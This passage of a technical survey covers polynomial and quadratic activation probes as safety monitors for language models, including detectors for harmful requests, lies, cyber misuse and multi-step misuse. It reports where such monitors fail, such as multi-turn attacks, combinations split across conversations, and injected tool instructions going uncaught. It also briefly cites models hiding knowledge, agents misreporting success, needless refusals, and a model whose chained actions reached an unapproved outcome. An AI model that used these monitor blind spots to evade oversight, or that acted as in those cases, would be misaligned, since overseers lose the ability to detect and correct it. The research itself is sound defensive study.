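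Some of the interactions do look meaningful. Koromilas and colleagues pick out "coffee" with "star" for Starbucks, and "genetic" with "mod" for genetically modified. They also used GPT-4o-mini to rate how well 70,000 of the stronger interactions matched the concept that their two latents would suggest together, and 12% scored above 0.9 out of 1. That percentage is hard to interpret without a rate for random pairs.

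Koromilas and colleagues also report that PolySAE can steer a model towards combined concepts. For example, adding its directions for "Canada" and "oil" made GPT-2 Small name the Keystone pipeline. PolySAE's directions worked better than an ordinary SAE's for 21 of 27 concepts. But the researchers added only the two latents' individual directions, dᵢ + dⱼ, and left out the interaction direction dᵢⱼ. The result suggests that PolySAE learns better individual latents, but it does not test the products.

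Claflin's *Feature Integration Spaces* (2026) measured more directly how much products of latents contribute. Claflin trained an SAE on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second model to predict the SAE's reconstruction error from its latents. This reduced the error by 23%, but linear terms accounted for 95.5% of the improvement, so products removed only about 1% of the original error. Products may still matter for particular combinations of features, since a rare conjunction contributes little to average error even when the SAE gets it completely wrong.

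*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses an encoder whose latents are quadratic in the activations, so a single latent can detect the XOR of two features. If binary features b₁ and b₂ have perpendicular directions φ₁ and φ₂ of length 1, a latent that squares (φ₁ − φ₂)·a outputs (b₁ − b₂)², which equals their XOR.

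## When is a quadratic probe worth using?

A probe can multiply activations directly, without a dictionary. A quadratic probe adds products of activations to the usual score:

c + w·a + a·Qa

where Q is a symmetric d × d table with a weight for each pair of activations. Substituting a = Φb shows what this does to the features. Since bᵢ² = bᵢ when bᵢ is 0 or 1, the last term is a sum of two parts:

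- bᵢ(φᵢ·Qφᵢ) for every feature i
- 2bᵢbⱼ(φᵢ·Qφⱼ) for every pair of features i and j

The second part contains products of features, which a linear score cannot include. When the feature directions are perpendicular, the probe can give each pair any weight, so it can compute XOR as b₁ + b₂ − 2b₁b₂ and the two-pair monitor, "1 and 2, or 3 and 4", as b₁b₂ + b₃b₄ > 1/2. In superposition, the weights are again constrained, because a million features have 500 billion pairs, but with 4,096 dimensions Q has only about 8.4 million independent entries.

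Three-way parity needs a probe of degree at least 3. Minsky and Papert proved that k-way parity needs a polynomial of degree k in the features. The same bound applies to probes because each activation is a weighted sum of features, so a polynomial of degree ℓ in the activations has degree at most ℓ in the features. However, degree 2 is enough if at most two of the three features are ever on together.

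Products also cope well with interference. Let x₁ and x₂ be noisy linear readings of two features. The XOR rule x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ > 1/2 is the same as

(1 − 2x₁)(1 − 2x₂) < 0

which holds when exactly one reading is above 1/2. The quadratic probe therefore gives the same answer as applying a threshold to each feature first. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions and 100 other active features, each reading crosses its threshold wrongly about 0.07% of the time, so the XOR is wrong on about 0.14% of inputs.

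Even for AND, which a linear probe can read, the quadratic rule x₁x₂ > 1/2 is more accurate. If the errors in the two readings are independent, the rule gives false alarms on about 0.14% of near misses and misses about 0.5% of true conjunctions, while a linear probe gets 1.2% of each wrong. On a near miss, the present feature reads about 1 and the missing feature about 0, so the product is close to the missing feature's reading. The quadratic rule is therefore affected mostly by the error in that reading, while a linear probe is affected by the sum of both errors.

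### The number of weights

A complete polynomial of degree ℓ in d activations has C(d + ℓ, ℓ) coefficients, which is (d + 2)(d + 1)/2 for degree 2. Low-rank forms need far fewer because they multiply a few weighted sums instead of every pair of activations. The simplest has one product:

(u·a + p)(v·a + q) + w·a + c

The XOR rule above has exactly this form. The rank is the number of products.

| Probe on 4,096 activations | Weights |
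|---|---|
| Linear | 4,097 |
| Linear plus one product | 12,291 |
| Linear plus 64 squares | 266,305 |
| Complete quadratic | 8,394,753 |
| Complete cubic | about 11.5 billion |

*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses powers of single weighted sums of the activations, such as (u·a)² and (u·a)³. For degree 2, squares can express any product of two sums, though they may need twice as many terms, since xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. PolySAE's decoder uses fewer weights through a similar method.

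A complete quadratic probe is slow to train even on small models. When Lee and Kondor trained one on the 512-dimensional activations of Pythia-70M to tell singular words from plural ones, training took 44 minutes, compared with 38 seconds for a linear probe, and the quadratic probe was no more accurate. With 768-dimensional activations, training did not converge within their compute limit.

### Why polynomials?

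Other nonlinear functions can also compute XOR, but Lee and Kondor argue for polynomials because the coordinates of an activation vector are partly arbitrary. Multiplying a model's final-layer activations by an invertible matrix doesn't change its outputs if the output weights are adjusted to compensate. Conversely, they prove that under mild conditions, if two models with linear output layers always give the same output scores, an affine map (multiplication by an invertible matrix, then addition of a constant vector) turns one model's final-layer activations into the other's.

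They therefore require a family of probes to be stable under affine maps, meaning that if it contains a probe f(a), it also contains f(Aa + t) for every invertible matrix A and vector t. They also require every probe in the family to be a weighted sum of a fixed, finite list of continuous functions, which limits how much a probe can learn by itself. They prove that the only such families, apart from the one containing just the zero function, are the sets of all polynomials of degree at most ℓ, for some ℓ. Linear probes are the case ℓ = 1.

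A single activation x is enough to show the main steps of the proof. A stable family that contains f(x) also contains its shifted copies f(x + t), and hence its derivatives. The family is finite-dimensional, so only finitely many of these derivatives can be independent, and f must satisfy a linear differential equation whose solutions combine polynomials with exponentials. Rescaling x turns eˣ into e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on, which are all independent, so the family cannot contain them all. Only polynomials remain, and differentiating xˡ gives every lower power.

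The theorem justifies using degree as a scale of difficulty, but it does not show that polynomial probes work better than small neural networks. ReLU networks with one hidden layer of fixed width are also stable, because the first layer can absorb any affine map. The theorem excludes them only because it requires the sum of two probes to stay in the same family, and the sum of two such networks can require a wider one. Low-rank quadratics also fail this condition, since adding two probes of rank 1 can give rank 2, so Lee and Kondor prove the stability of low-rank quadratics separately. The symmetry is also exact only at the final layer, whereas probes usually read middle layers.

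A quadratic probe that keeps only a few products of individual activations is not stable when the coordinates change. Lee and Kondor fitted one with 50 such products, then changed the coordinates without allowing any new products. Its predictions became far worse than always guessing the average. A complete quadratic avoids this problem because it can be rewritten exactly in the new coordinates.

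### Subjects and verbs

A subject and verb agree in number when both are singular or both are plural, which is the negation of XOR. Lee and Kondor tested whether probes could detect this in three Pythia models. They first trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties such as number, tense and part of speech. They applied these to a subject and a verb taken from different sentences, which gave 60 scores per pair, and then trained a second probe on the scores. The AUCs were:

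| Model | Linear | Linear plus one product | Complete quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.733 | 0.901 | 0.819 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.740 | 0.930 | 0.855 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.755 | 0.955 | 0.872 |

A probe with one product beat the linear probe by 16.8 to 20.0 points. The complete quadratic probe did worse because it overfitted. With 4,000 training pairs, its AUC on the training data was at least 0.995.

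If the four settings were equally common and the features were read perfectly, every linear score would have an AUC of exactly 0.5 for XOR. The linear probe probably did better because some settings are more common than others. For example, if both words were singular in 74% of the agreeing pairs, counting singular words would give an AUC of 0.74.

Starting from trained probes also helped. On Pythia-410M, a quadratic probe on only the number scores and their products (nine inputs) had a balanced accuracy of 86%, while one on the raw activations and their products (3,072 inputs) reached 73%. The comparison somewhat disadvantages raw activations, because the second probe multiplied only matching coordinates of the subject and verb, a shortcut that depends on the coordinate system. Still, someone who knows which features matter can use labels for each one to reduce the activations to a few numbers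 before computing products.

A harder target was the XOR of agreement and tense. Adding one product term raised the AUC from 0.61–0.64 to about 0.80. This target is the parity of subject number, verb number and tense, or its negation, so a degree-2 probe could not classify it perfectly if all eight combinations of the three features' values occurred.

Lee and Kondor also tested conjunctions of three properties, such as a plural noun that is the object of a verb. Degree 2 improved the AUC by 0.2 to 2.0 points over degree 1, and degree 3 added at most another 0.1. Conjunctions are threshold functions, so a linear probe can already detect them, and products mainly reduce the effect of noise. Cubic terms can help more with other functions, such as three-way parity, which needed degree 3 in the experiment with three true-or-false facts described earlier.

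### Harmful answers and needless refusals

A model can fail its safety policy by complying with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. If feature 1 is "the request is harmful" and feature 2 is "the model refused", failure is their XOR.

Lee and Kondor tested this on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave it 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, each under two sets of instructions, one that stressed safety and one that stressed only helpfulness. This produced 2,000 responses. They trained one probe to detect harmful requests from the activations on the prompt, and another to detect refusals from the activations on the response. Both were almost perfect, with AUCs of 0.999 and 0.992. A third probe then had to detect failures from those two scores alone:

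| Probe on the two scores | AUC on 600 test responses | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.906 | 0.863–0.946 |
| Linear plus one product | 0.976 | 0.959–0.989 |
| Complete quadratic | 0.974 | 0.956–0.988 |

The linear probe may fail completely on one of the two errors despite its AUC of 0.906. For example, the linear score "harm minus refusal" is 1 when the model complies with a harmful request, 0 when it behaves correctly and −1 when it refuses a harmless request. This score ranks every harmful answer above all correct behaviour and every needless refusal below it. Its AUC therefore equals the proportion of failures that are harmful answers, and would be 0.906 if they made up about 91% of failures. Separate results for the two errors would reveal such a failure.

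With two scores this good, a quadratic probe is convenient but unnecessary. Two linear alarms, one for "harmful and not refused" and one for "refused and not harmful", can detect both failures and show which one occurred. A quadratic probe is more useful when the scores are noisy and there are enough labelled examples to fit the combination. In the agreement test on Pythia-410M, a fixed rule that applied thresholds to the scores had a balanced accuracy of 80.5%, about six points below the fitted quadratic.

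### Harmful prompts without known parts

For most monitoring tasks, nobody can list the features that make an input dangerous, so the probe has to learn which products are useful from examples labelled by overall category.

Oldfield and colleagues tried this with truncated polynomial classifiers, which add terms up to degree 5. They start with an ordinary linear probe, freeze its weights, train the squared terms, freeze those, and continue one degree at a time. The classifier works when stopped after any degree, so a monitor can compute the higher terms only when the lower ones leave the answer uncertain. On Gemma 3 27B, this cascade often matched the full polynomial while using only slightly more weights per prompt, on average, than the linear probe.

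They trained and tested on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many adversarial ones, with 86,800 for training and 1,700 for testing. The test F1 scores, in percent, were:

| Model | Linear | Small neural network | Polynomial, degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
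| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe beat the linear probe by 0.04 to 1.35 points. Most of its gain on Gemma and Llama needed only degree 2, since a probe made of squares scored 88.79 on Gemma and 84.78 on Llama. On Qwen3, the polynomial probe led by 1.85 points on held-out training data, but almost none of that lead remained on the test set.

The polynomial probe's advantage was larger for some kinds of harm. On Gemma, the polynomial was almost ten percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on prompts about private individuals and on prompts involving stereotypes and discrimination. These are the largest gains among many categories, so repeating the experiment would probably give smaller ones.

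The polynomial also did better on data from other sources. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, it caught 82% of toxic prompts and flagged 8% of non-toxic ones, compared with 79% and 13% for the linear probe. Changing the threshold alone could not improve both figures. However, the test covered only one layer of one model. On OpenAI's moderation data, both probes flagged about a third of harmless texts.

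None of these gains shows that harmfulness depends on an XOR, because products can also reduce noise or fit a slightly curved boundary. Oldfield and colleagues average the activations over all tokens before multiplying. If two features are each on for one token in a 100-token prompt, averaging scales each to 1/100 of its value and their product to 1/10,000. The method is therefore better at detecting combinations of features that persist through much of the prompt than combinations of brief ones.

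Gains like these may also come from a poorly fitted linear probe. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) found that small neural networks beat every linear probe on trivia questions, at all layers of three models. It notes that such a gap can appear when the linear method poorly estimates the covariance, which describes how the activations vary together. A fair comparison therefore needs a linear probe with enough data and suitable regularisation.

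### When the new data are different

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested quadratic probes on a harder problem, which was to detect lies of a different kind from those in the training data. They trained on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The four test sets included models hiding a user's gender and models denying that they knew something hazardous. The average AUCs were:

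| Model | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, two layers | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-2-27B, activations and SAE latents | 0.49 | 0.54 |

On Gemma, most of the quadratic probe's advantage over the linear probe came from the set about hazardous knowledge, where it raised the AUC from 0.35 to 0.54 on activations and from 0.31 to 0.48 on SAE latents. Guessing gives 0.5, so the quadratic probe only replaced a reversed ranking with a nearly random one, and neither probe is usable on this set.

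The information was available to a linear probe with suitable training data. Moustafa and colleagues asked the model whether its last response was deceptive, and trained a new linear probe on half of each test set. The average AUC on the other half was 0.93 for Mistral and 0.77 for Gemma. The main difficulty was therefore learning which direction to use. Product terms cannot solve that problem, and may make it worse when data are scarce. Oldfield and colleagues had over 80 times as many examples, and expected their polynomials to need stronger regularisation with small datasets.

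*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports a similar pattern for truthfulness in medical answers. A small neural network improved on a linear probe's AUC by only 0.037 on average, and the confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of 16 comparisons. An even simpler probe used the difference between the average activations for true and false answers as its direction. On the style of text furthest from the training data, its AUC was 0.070 higher on average than the fitted linear probe's.

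High-degree probes are also sensitive to changes in the size of activations. If activations are 1.5 times as large on new inputs as in training, a linear term grows by a factor of 1.5, a squared term by 2.25 and a fifth-degree term by 7.6. The weights learned in training may then no longer balance the terms correctly.

### Does the probe compute the combination itself?

Researchers often avoid nonlinear probes because a flexible probe may solve the task on its own. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) gives this reason for preferring linear probes, although its preliminary nonlinear probes were more accurate and led to the same conclusions.

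The objection is correct for claims about what a model represents, because a quadratic probe can compute a function that the model doesn't. If a model writes "Alice" and "not" along separate directions and never combines them, the probe can still compute their XOR perfectly. Its success shows that both features are readable, but not that the model has computed the XOR.

Linear probes are open to the same objection for simpler functions. A linear probe can compute less by itself than a quadratic one, but it can still detect an AND that no layer has computed, by adding the two features and applying a threshold. It is therefore more informative to report the lowest degree that works on the full activation vector and compare it with the degree the function needs when no layer has combined its features. For balanced XOR, a linear probe can reach at most 75% accuracy on separate features, so 95%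 accuracy is evidence that an earlier layer has combined them. The same accuracy from a quadratic probe is not evidence of this, because the probe can compute XOR from the separate features itself.

An alarm must work on new inputs, but it does not matter whether the model or the probe computes the combination. Restricting the alarm to degree 1 does not guarantee that it will work on new inputs. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that linear truth probes failed on negated statements, perhaps because they had learned something that only correlated with truth in training. It therefore prioritizes tests on data from a different distribution. A quadratic alarm should pass the same tests and outperform a well-trained linear probe. Where the parts of the combination are known, it should also outperform a fixed rule that applies a threshold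 to each part.

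## Can a probe catch a dangerous combination of harmless features?

Whether a probe can catch a dangerous combination depends first on the combination's Boolean form. Four simple forms cover many of the combinations a monitor might need to detect. The tests below assume that the features have separate directions and that no earlier layer has combined them.

| Dangerous when | Example | Test on one linear score |
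|---|---|---|
| All k features are on | A program encrypts files, deletes backups and demands payment | b₁ + b₂ + b₃ > 2.5 |
| At least t of k are on | A message shows three of five signs of fraud | b₁ + … + b₅ > 2.5 |
| One is on without another | An agent deletes data without permission | b₁ − b₂ > 0.5 |
| Two features disagree | An agent's report of success or failure doesn't match what happened | None |

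A single SAE latent with a fixed threshold can express the same three forms as a linear probe, though training may not produce the right latent. A mismatch is an XOR, so detecting it requires two linear alarms, a quadratic probe, or a probe on suitable latents. But often only one direction of a mismatch is dangerous. An agent that reports success after failing is more worrying than one that reports failure after succeeding, and a linear probe can detect "reported success without success" because it is a one-without-another rule.

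Rules about permission are hard to monitor for a different reason. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that an agent's action is harmful when it exceeds the authority granted to the agent, and that the model's inputs don't specify that authority. If so, the activations don't contain this information either, and the monitor has to get it from another source.

Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, write rules of this kind explicitly. They train a detector for 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat or discussing taxation, and combine its outputs with AND and OR. Their phishing rule fires when "creating content" is present with at least one of three other elements: telling someone to click, telling them to provide something, and personal information. One linear score can express this rule if "creating content" has a weight of 3, the other three elements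 have a weight of 1 each, and the threshold is 3.5.

Eight of their nine rules are linear threshold functions. The exception, the romance scam rule, requires emotional engagement, at least one of eight elements such as "buy" and "click", and either "build trust" or "masquerade as human". When emotional engagement is present, the rule should fire on "buy" with "build trust" and on "click" with "masquerade as human", but not on "buy" with "click" or on "build trust" with "masquerade as human". No single linear score can do this, for the same reason as with the two-pair monitor.

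### One alarm in full

Even when a linear probe can express a rule, most of its alarms may be false. Suppose a model has 10,000 features, each independently active on 1% of inputs, always with strength 1. Their directions are random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions. Each input gives one activation vector, and interference is normally distributed around zero. An input is dangerous if features 1 and 2 are both active.

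Both features are on in 1% × 1% of inputs, or 100 in a million. Exactly one is on in 2 × 1% × 99%, or 19,800 in a million. As in the earlier noise estimate for 4,096 dimensions, about 100 other features are on at a time. Interference therefore has a standard deviation of 0.156 for one reading and 0.221 for the sum of two.

As in that estimate, a linear probe that fires when the sum exceeds 1.5 misclassifies 1.18% of inputs with one or both features on. It therefore catches 98.8% of dangerous inputs but raises 234 false alarms on the 19,800 near misses.

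The alternative is to apply a threshold of 0.5 to each reading and fire only if both exceed it. As before, each reading falls on the wrong side of its threshold 0.069% of the time. In a million inputs, the two alarms behave as follows:

| Input | Number | Alarms: sum above 1.5 | Alarms: both readings above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features on | 100 | 98.8 | 99.9 |
| Exactly one on | 19,800 | 234 | 13.6 |
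| Neither on | 980,100 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Share of alarms that are true | | 30% | 88% |

The linear probe does badly because near misses are 198 times as common as dangerous inputs. For k independent features, each on with probability p, the ratio is k(1 − p)/p. The false-alarm rate on near misses must therefore be below about p/k, which is 0.5% here, for at least half of the alarms to be true. Larger combinations are harder: with five features at the same rate, about 2% of the linear probe's alarms would be true, compared with 72% when each feature has its own threshold.

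Moving the threshold helps, and so does choosing better directions. The directions above ignore what is known about the other features. The bound given earlier on average interference, (m − d)/(d(m − 1)), is 41% below 1/d for 10,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, and random feature directions nearly allow a probe to reach it. (With a million features there would be almost nothing to gain.)

| Alarm | Dangerous inputs caught | Alarms that are true |
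|---|---|---|
| Sum above 1.5 | 98.8% | 30% |
| Sum above 1.7 | 91% | 86% |
| Sum above 1.5, best directions | 99.8% | 76% |
| Both readings above 0.5 | 99.9% | 88% |
| Both readings above 0.6 | 99.0% | 99% |
| Both readings above 0.5, best directions | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

A trained probe has 4,096 weights to learn, so it can approach the best directions only with enough data. A million labelled inputs contain about 10,000 examples of each feature but only 100 of the pair, which is another reason to train a detector for each feature.

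Correlation between the two features changes the precision, the share of alarms that are true, without changing either error rate. If each feature is on in half of the inputs where the other is on, a million inputs contain 5,000 dangerous cases and 10,000 near misses, and 98% of the linear probe's alarms are true. If each is on in only 0.1% of the inputs where the other is on, there are ten dangerous cases, and the share of true alarms falls to 4%, or to 41% with separate thresholds. A dangerous combination could well be of the second type if people have few legitimate reasons to combine its parts. Correlations with other features matter too, as in the example of Christmas and December.

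### Training and test data

The calculation assumed that the threshold was in the right place, but training on the wrong examples will misplace it. Suppose the positive examples have both features on and the negative examples have neither. Their average scores along φ₁ + φ₂ are 2 and 0, so training puts the threshold near 1, which is also the average score of near misses. The probe then fires on about half of all near misses, giving 9,900 false alarms for 100 correct detections on the million inputs above. But a test set built the same way contains no near misses, so the probe makes only about three errors per million on it.

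If the negative examples include one feature of the combination but never the other, the probe can learn to detect only the missing feature. For example, suppose the harmless examples for a ransomware monitor include demands for payment but no encryption. Detecting encryption is then enough to separate the two classes, and a probe that does only this will also flag ordinary backup software that encrypts files.

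Much of a linear probe's accuracy can evidently come from things that tend to appear alongside the object it is meant to detect. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes on an image model to detect 148 objects, such as horses. For each object, they then trained a second probe, using images the first had wrongly flagged as its positive examples. The second horse probe, for instance, had no horses among its positive examples. These second probes still averaged 74% accuracy at detecting the real objects, compared with 81% for ordinary probes.

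To keep a probe from relying on only one part of a conjunction, a dataset can include every combination of the parts being present or absent. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) does this for 167 pairs of an image and a prompt that are harmless separately but harmful together. It makes four versions of each pair by keeping the original and replacing the image, the prompt or both with a benign substitute. Only the original is labeled positive, so neither the image nor the prompt alone is enough to separate the classes.

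Even so, the paper cautions that a direction found from these data contains the combined signal without isolating it. A short calculation shows why. Let τ be the change in the average activation that the original image causes alone, ρ the change that the original prompt causes alone, and ξ the extra change when both are present. The positive version then differs from the average of the three negatives by

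τ + ρ + ξ − (τ + ρ)/3 = (2/3)τ + (2/3)ρ + ξ

A linear probe used as an alarm can use all three terms, and it can detect the conjunction even if ξ is zero. But a researcher who wants to show that the model itself has combined the image and the prompt needs to isolate ξ, using the difference of differences from the XOR experiments.

Natural data rarely supply enough joint cases. If k independent features are each on with probability p, all of them are on in a fraction pᵏ of inputs, so seeing 100 joint cases takes 100/pᵏ inputs on average. (For a 95% chance of at least 100, the figure is about 117/pᵏ.)

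| Features in the combination | Each on in 10% of inputs | Each on in 1% | Each on in 1 of 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 1 million | 6.4 billion |
| 3 | 100,000 | 100 million | 51 trillion |
| 5 | 10 million | 1 trillion | 3 × 10²¹ |

Positively correlated features require fewer inputs. If two features are each active on 1% of inputs, and each is active half the time when the other is, 20,000 inputs are enough.

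Near misses can also be scarce. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives log(0.05)/log(1 − α) as the minimum number of independent negatives needed to set a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate below α with 95% confidence. For a 5% rate, that is 59 negatives. The two-feature alarm needs a rate of at most 0.5% on near misses, which requires 598 of them. About 30,000 natural inputs would contain that many. For five features, the rate must be at most 0.2%, which requires 1,497 near misses. Finding that many would take about 30 billion natural inputs, so someone would have to write them instead. But the guarantee assumes that the examples used to set the threshold resemble the inputs the alarm will be used on, and written examples may not.

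### Probes as a first filter

Low precision is less of a problem when a probe only selects inputs for a slower monitor to check. If we lower the threshold on the sum in the worked example to 1.3, the probe flags about 1,800 of every million inputs (0.18%) and misses only one in 1,300 dangerous inputs.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues tested a system of this kind on Llama-3.3-70B. They trained probes on synthetic texts to detect whether an interaction could lead to significant harm, then tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes and conversations with tool-using assistants. The average AUC was above 0.91, similar to that of medium-sized language models used as monitors, with about a millionth of the compute. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared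 with 55% for the best language model. At that setting, about 30% of the probe's alarms would be correct if one input in 100 were high-stakes, and fewer than 1% would be correct if one in 10,000 were.

McKenzie and colleagues sent the inputs their probe was least sure about to a language model and averaged its score with the probe's. The combination did better than either monitor alone for all but the strongest language model. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used also helped noticeably.

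One study of a probe for high-stakes text did not test combinations of harmless parts. It labeled the stakes of each whole text and did not vary the parts separately. One of its handwritten examples suggests why such a test would be useful. The probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but did not flag the same question without the word "emergency".

Gao found a similar gap on the same benchmark between how well a monitor ranks examples and how many positives it catches at a fixed threshold. A monitor that used both activations and the visible text had an AUC of 0.957 but caught 64% of positives at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. On AgentDojo, which tests whether tool-using agents follow malicious instructions hidden in tool results, a probe had an AUC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% setting.

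### Honesty with few positive examples

Tyagi and Heimersheim address the shortage of positive examples more directly. Besides spam, they tested whether probes on Llama-3.3-70B could detect dishonest answers. With one to ten positives, adding a surplus of honest answers raised the AUC of the five best probes by 0.055 on average. On the spam task, they also had a language model write new positives based on the real ones. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but multiplying them by ten or twenty made the probes worse.

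Neither task tests whether a probe can detect a combination of harmless parts. Dishonesty is a mismatch between what a model believes and what it states, but Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only questions that the model answered correctly under neutral prompts. Because the model's belief is then always treated as correct, the mismatch reduces to a single feature, whether the stated answer is false. Their results on extra negatives are encouraging for conjunctions only if those negatives include near misses, which have some of the parts but not all. Rewriting positive examples cannot produce near misses, because a faithful rewrite keeps all the parts.

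### Cyber misuse as a conjunction

Monitors for cyber misuse come closer, because many security techniques are harmful only when someone has a malicious purpose. Kramár and colleagues trained and tested their Gemini probes on "hard negatives", harmless security requests that resemble attacks. These are near misses, with the technique present and the malice absent. They also used conversations of several turns in which malice becomes apparent only gradually, along with similar conversations that stay harmless. The error rates were:

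| Monitor | False alarms, short hard negatives | False alarms, harmless multi-turn | Missed, short attacks | Missed, multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 11.4% | 8.2% | 13.7% | 63.3% |
| Selected nonlinear probe | 6.7% | 11.5% | 8.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor | 14.1% | 19.7% | 8.6% | 13.5% |

All three monitors missed more of the multi-turn attacks than of the short ones. The selected probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and outputs the highest, so it can combine evidence from tokens further apart only if the model has carried the earlier information forward. The multi-turn attacks also end with openly malicious requests. A monitor could catch them from the last turn alone, so high accuracy on them would not show that it had combined harmless parts.

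These probes examine only what the user sends. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a probe from Reflection AI that follows the whole exchange, including the model's reasoning, answers and tool use. The probe updates a memory of 128 numbers at every token. They trained it on more than a million labelled segments of conversations between users and agents.

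In the training scenarios, purely offensive techniques are always harmful, while dual-use techniques, such as scanning a network, are harmful only with a malicious purpose. This rule, "an offensive technique, or both a dual-use technique and a malicious purpose", is a linear threshold function of the three features, so it does not itself require a nonlinear probe. Memory helps because the purpose may be stated long before the technique appears. At a threshold set to flag at most 5% of benign conversations, the probe with memory caught 93.1% of harmful segments, compared with 83.3% for a nonlinear probe without memory. It also flagged slightly more benign segments (10.8% against 8.7%), but it performed better overall across low false-alarm rates. The two were almost equal at finding conversations that contained harm anywhere, catching 94.1% and 92.7% respectively.

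The probe raised false alarms on 0.8% of segments in wholly benign conversations, but on 21% of the benign segments in conversations that also contained harm. Some of these may be mislabelled, since Alfano and colleagues found that many of the flagged segments did seem harmful. The rest would be mistakes on segments where the context is malicious but the current step is not. The main results pool dual-use and purely offensive techniques, so they don't measure how well the probe handles the conjunction.

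*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed monitors of this general type, in which a probe makes the first check. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a simpler, early use of SAEs in production, where probes on SAE latents detect a single property, the presence of personal information.

### Detecting the parts separately

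Rozenfeld and colleagues come closest to testing the approach that did best in the worked example. They trained their detector on examples of one element at a time, applied a threshold to each element, and then checked the rules against the results. This method needs no training examples of the full combination, although they used 50 misuse conversations per category to set the thresholds.

The test set for each of the nine categories contained 100 other misuse conversations and 500 harmless ones on related topics. The racism category, for example, included ordinary questions about the history of ethnic groups. On Mistral-7B, the rules' average false-alarm rate was below 1%, compared with 7% for a classifier trained on whole misuse conversations. The difference was largest for phishing, where the classifier flagged 35% of harmless conversations and the rule flagged almost none. Average balanced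 accuracy was 96% for the rules and 92% for the classifier.

This is good evidence that separate detectors reduce false alarms, but it has gaps. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and the test conversations, which probably makes the elements easier to recognise. The harmless conversations share a topic with the misuse, but they don't systematically include each element alone. The system also raised false alarms on 8.8% of UltraChat, a collection of general conversations, possibly because an element counts as present if it appears anywhere in the conversation, so two unrelated passages can satisfy a rule together. But checking the whole conversation is also useful. In 46% of the misuse conversations it caught, no single token had more than one element active.

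Combining detectors with OR doesn't solve the problem. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 linear probes for kinds of harm, such as employment scams and data theft, and used the highest score as the combined detector's output. The individual probes averaged 90% accuracy on data like their training data, but the combined detector averaged 65% on new datasets. Probes for separate harms may also have nothing to detect if every part of a combination is harmless.

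The alarm needs no rule if the model has already combined the parts into a single feature. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found a linear direction for harmful intent in each of 12 models, using only 100 examples per class. If a model represents a new combination as harmful, a probe using such a direction might detect it. But the direction changed almost completely with the method of collecting activations, so it may not correspond to a single feature that the model computes. Harmful prompts in standard benchmarks also usually contain something openly harmful, so the result may not extend to combinations of harmless parts.

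### Parts in separate conversations

A combination can also build up over many steps. OpenAI describes a long-running model whose actions could each look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome that nobody would have approved. After such incidents, OpenAI paused internal deployment of the model and rebuilt its safeguards to monitor whole sequences of actions. Within one conversation, a single activation vector can in principle represent such a combination, because attention lets the model use earlier tokens when it processes later ones.

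A probe that reads one conversation at a time cannot detect a combination split across two conversations if the model carries no memory between them. If feature 1 appears in the first conversation and feature 2 in the second, the activations in the second are the same whether or not the first took place, so any probe on them, linear or not, gives the same output in both cases. The recurrent probe of Alfano and colleagues has this limit too, because its memory resets at the start of each conversation.

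A monitor could instead record which features have appeared in each account's conversations and apply the AND to that record. But the more conversations an account has, the more likely both features are to appear by harmless coincidence. If two features each appear in 1% of conversations, independently, the probability that a given one appears at least once in 100 conversations is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Even with perfect detection of both features, the rule would flag about 40% of accounts with 100 conversations by chance.
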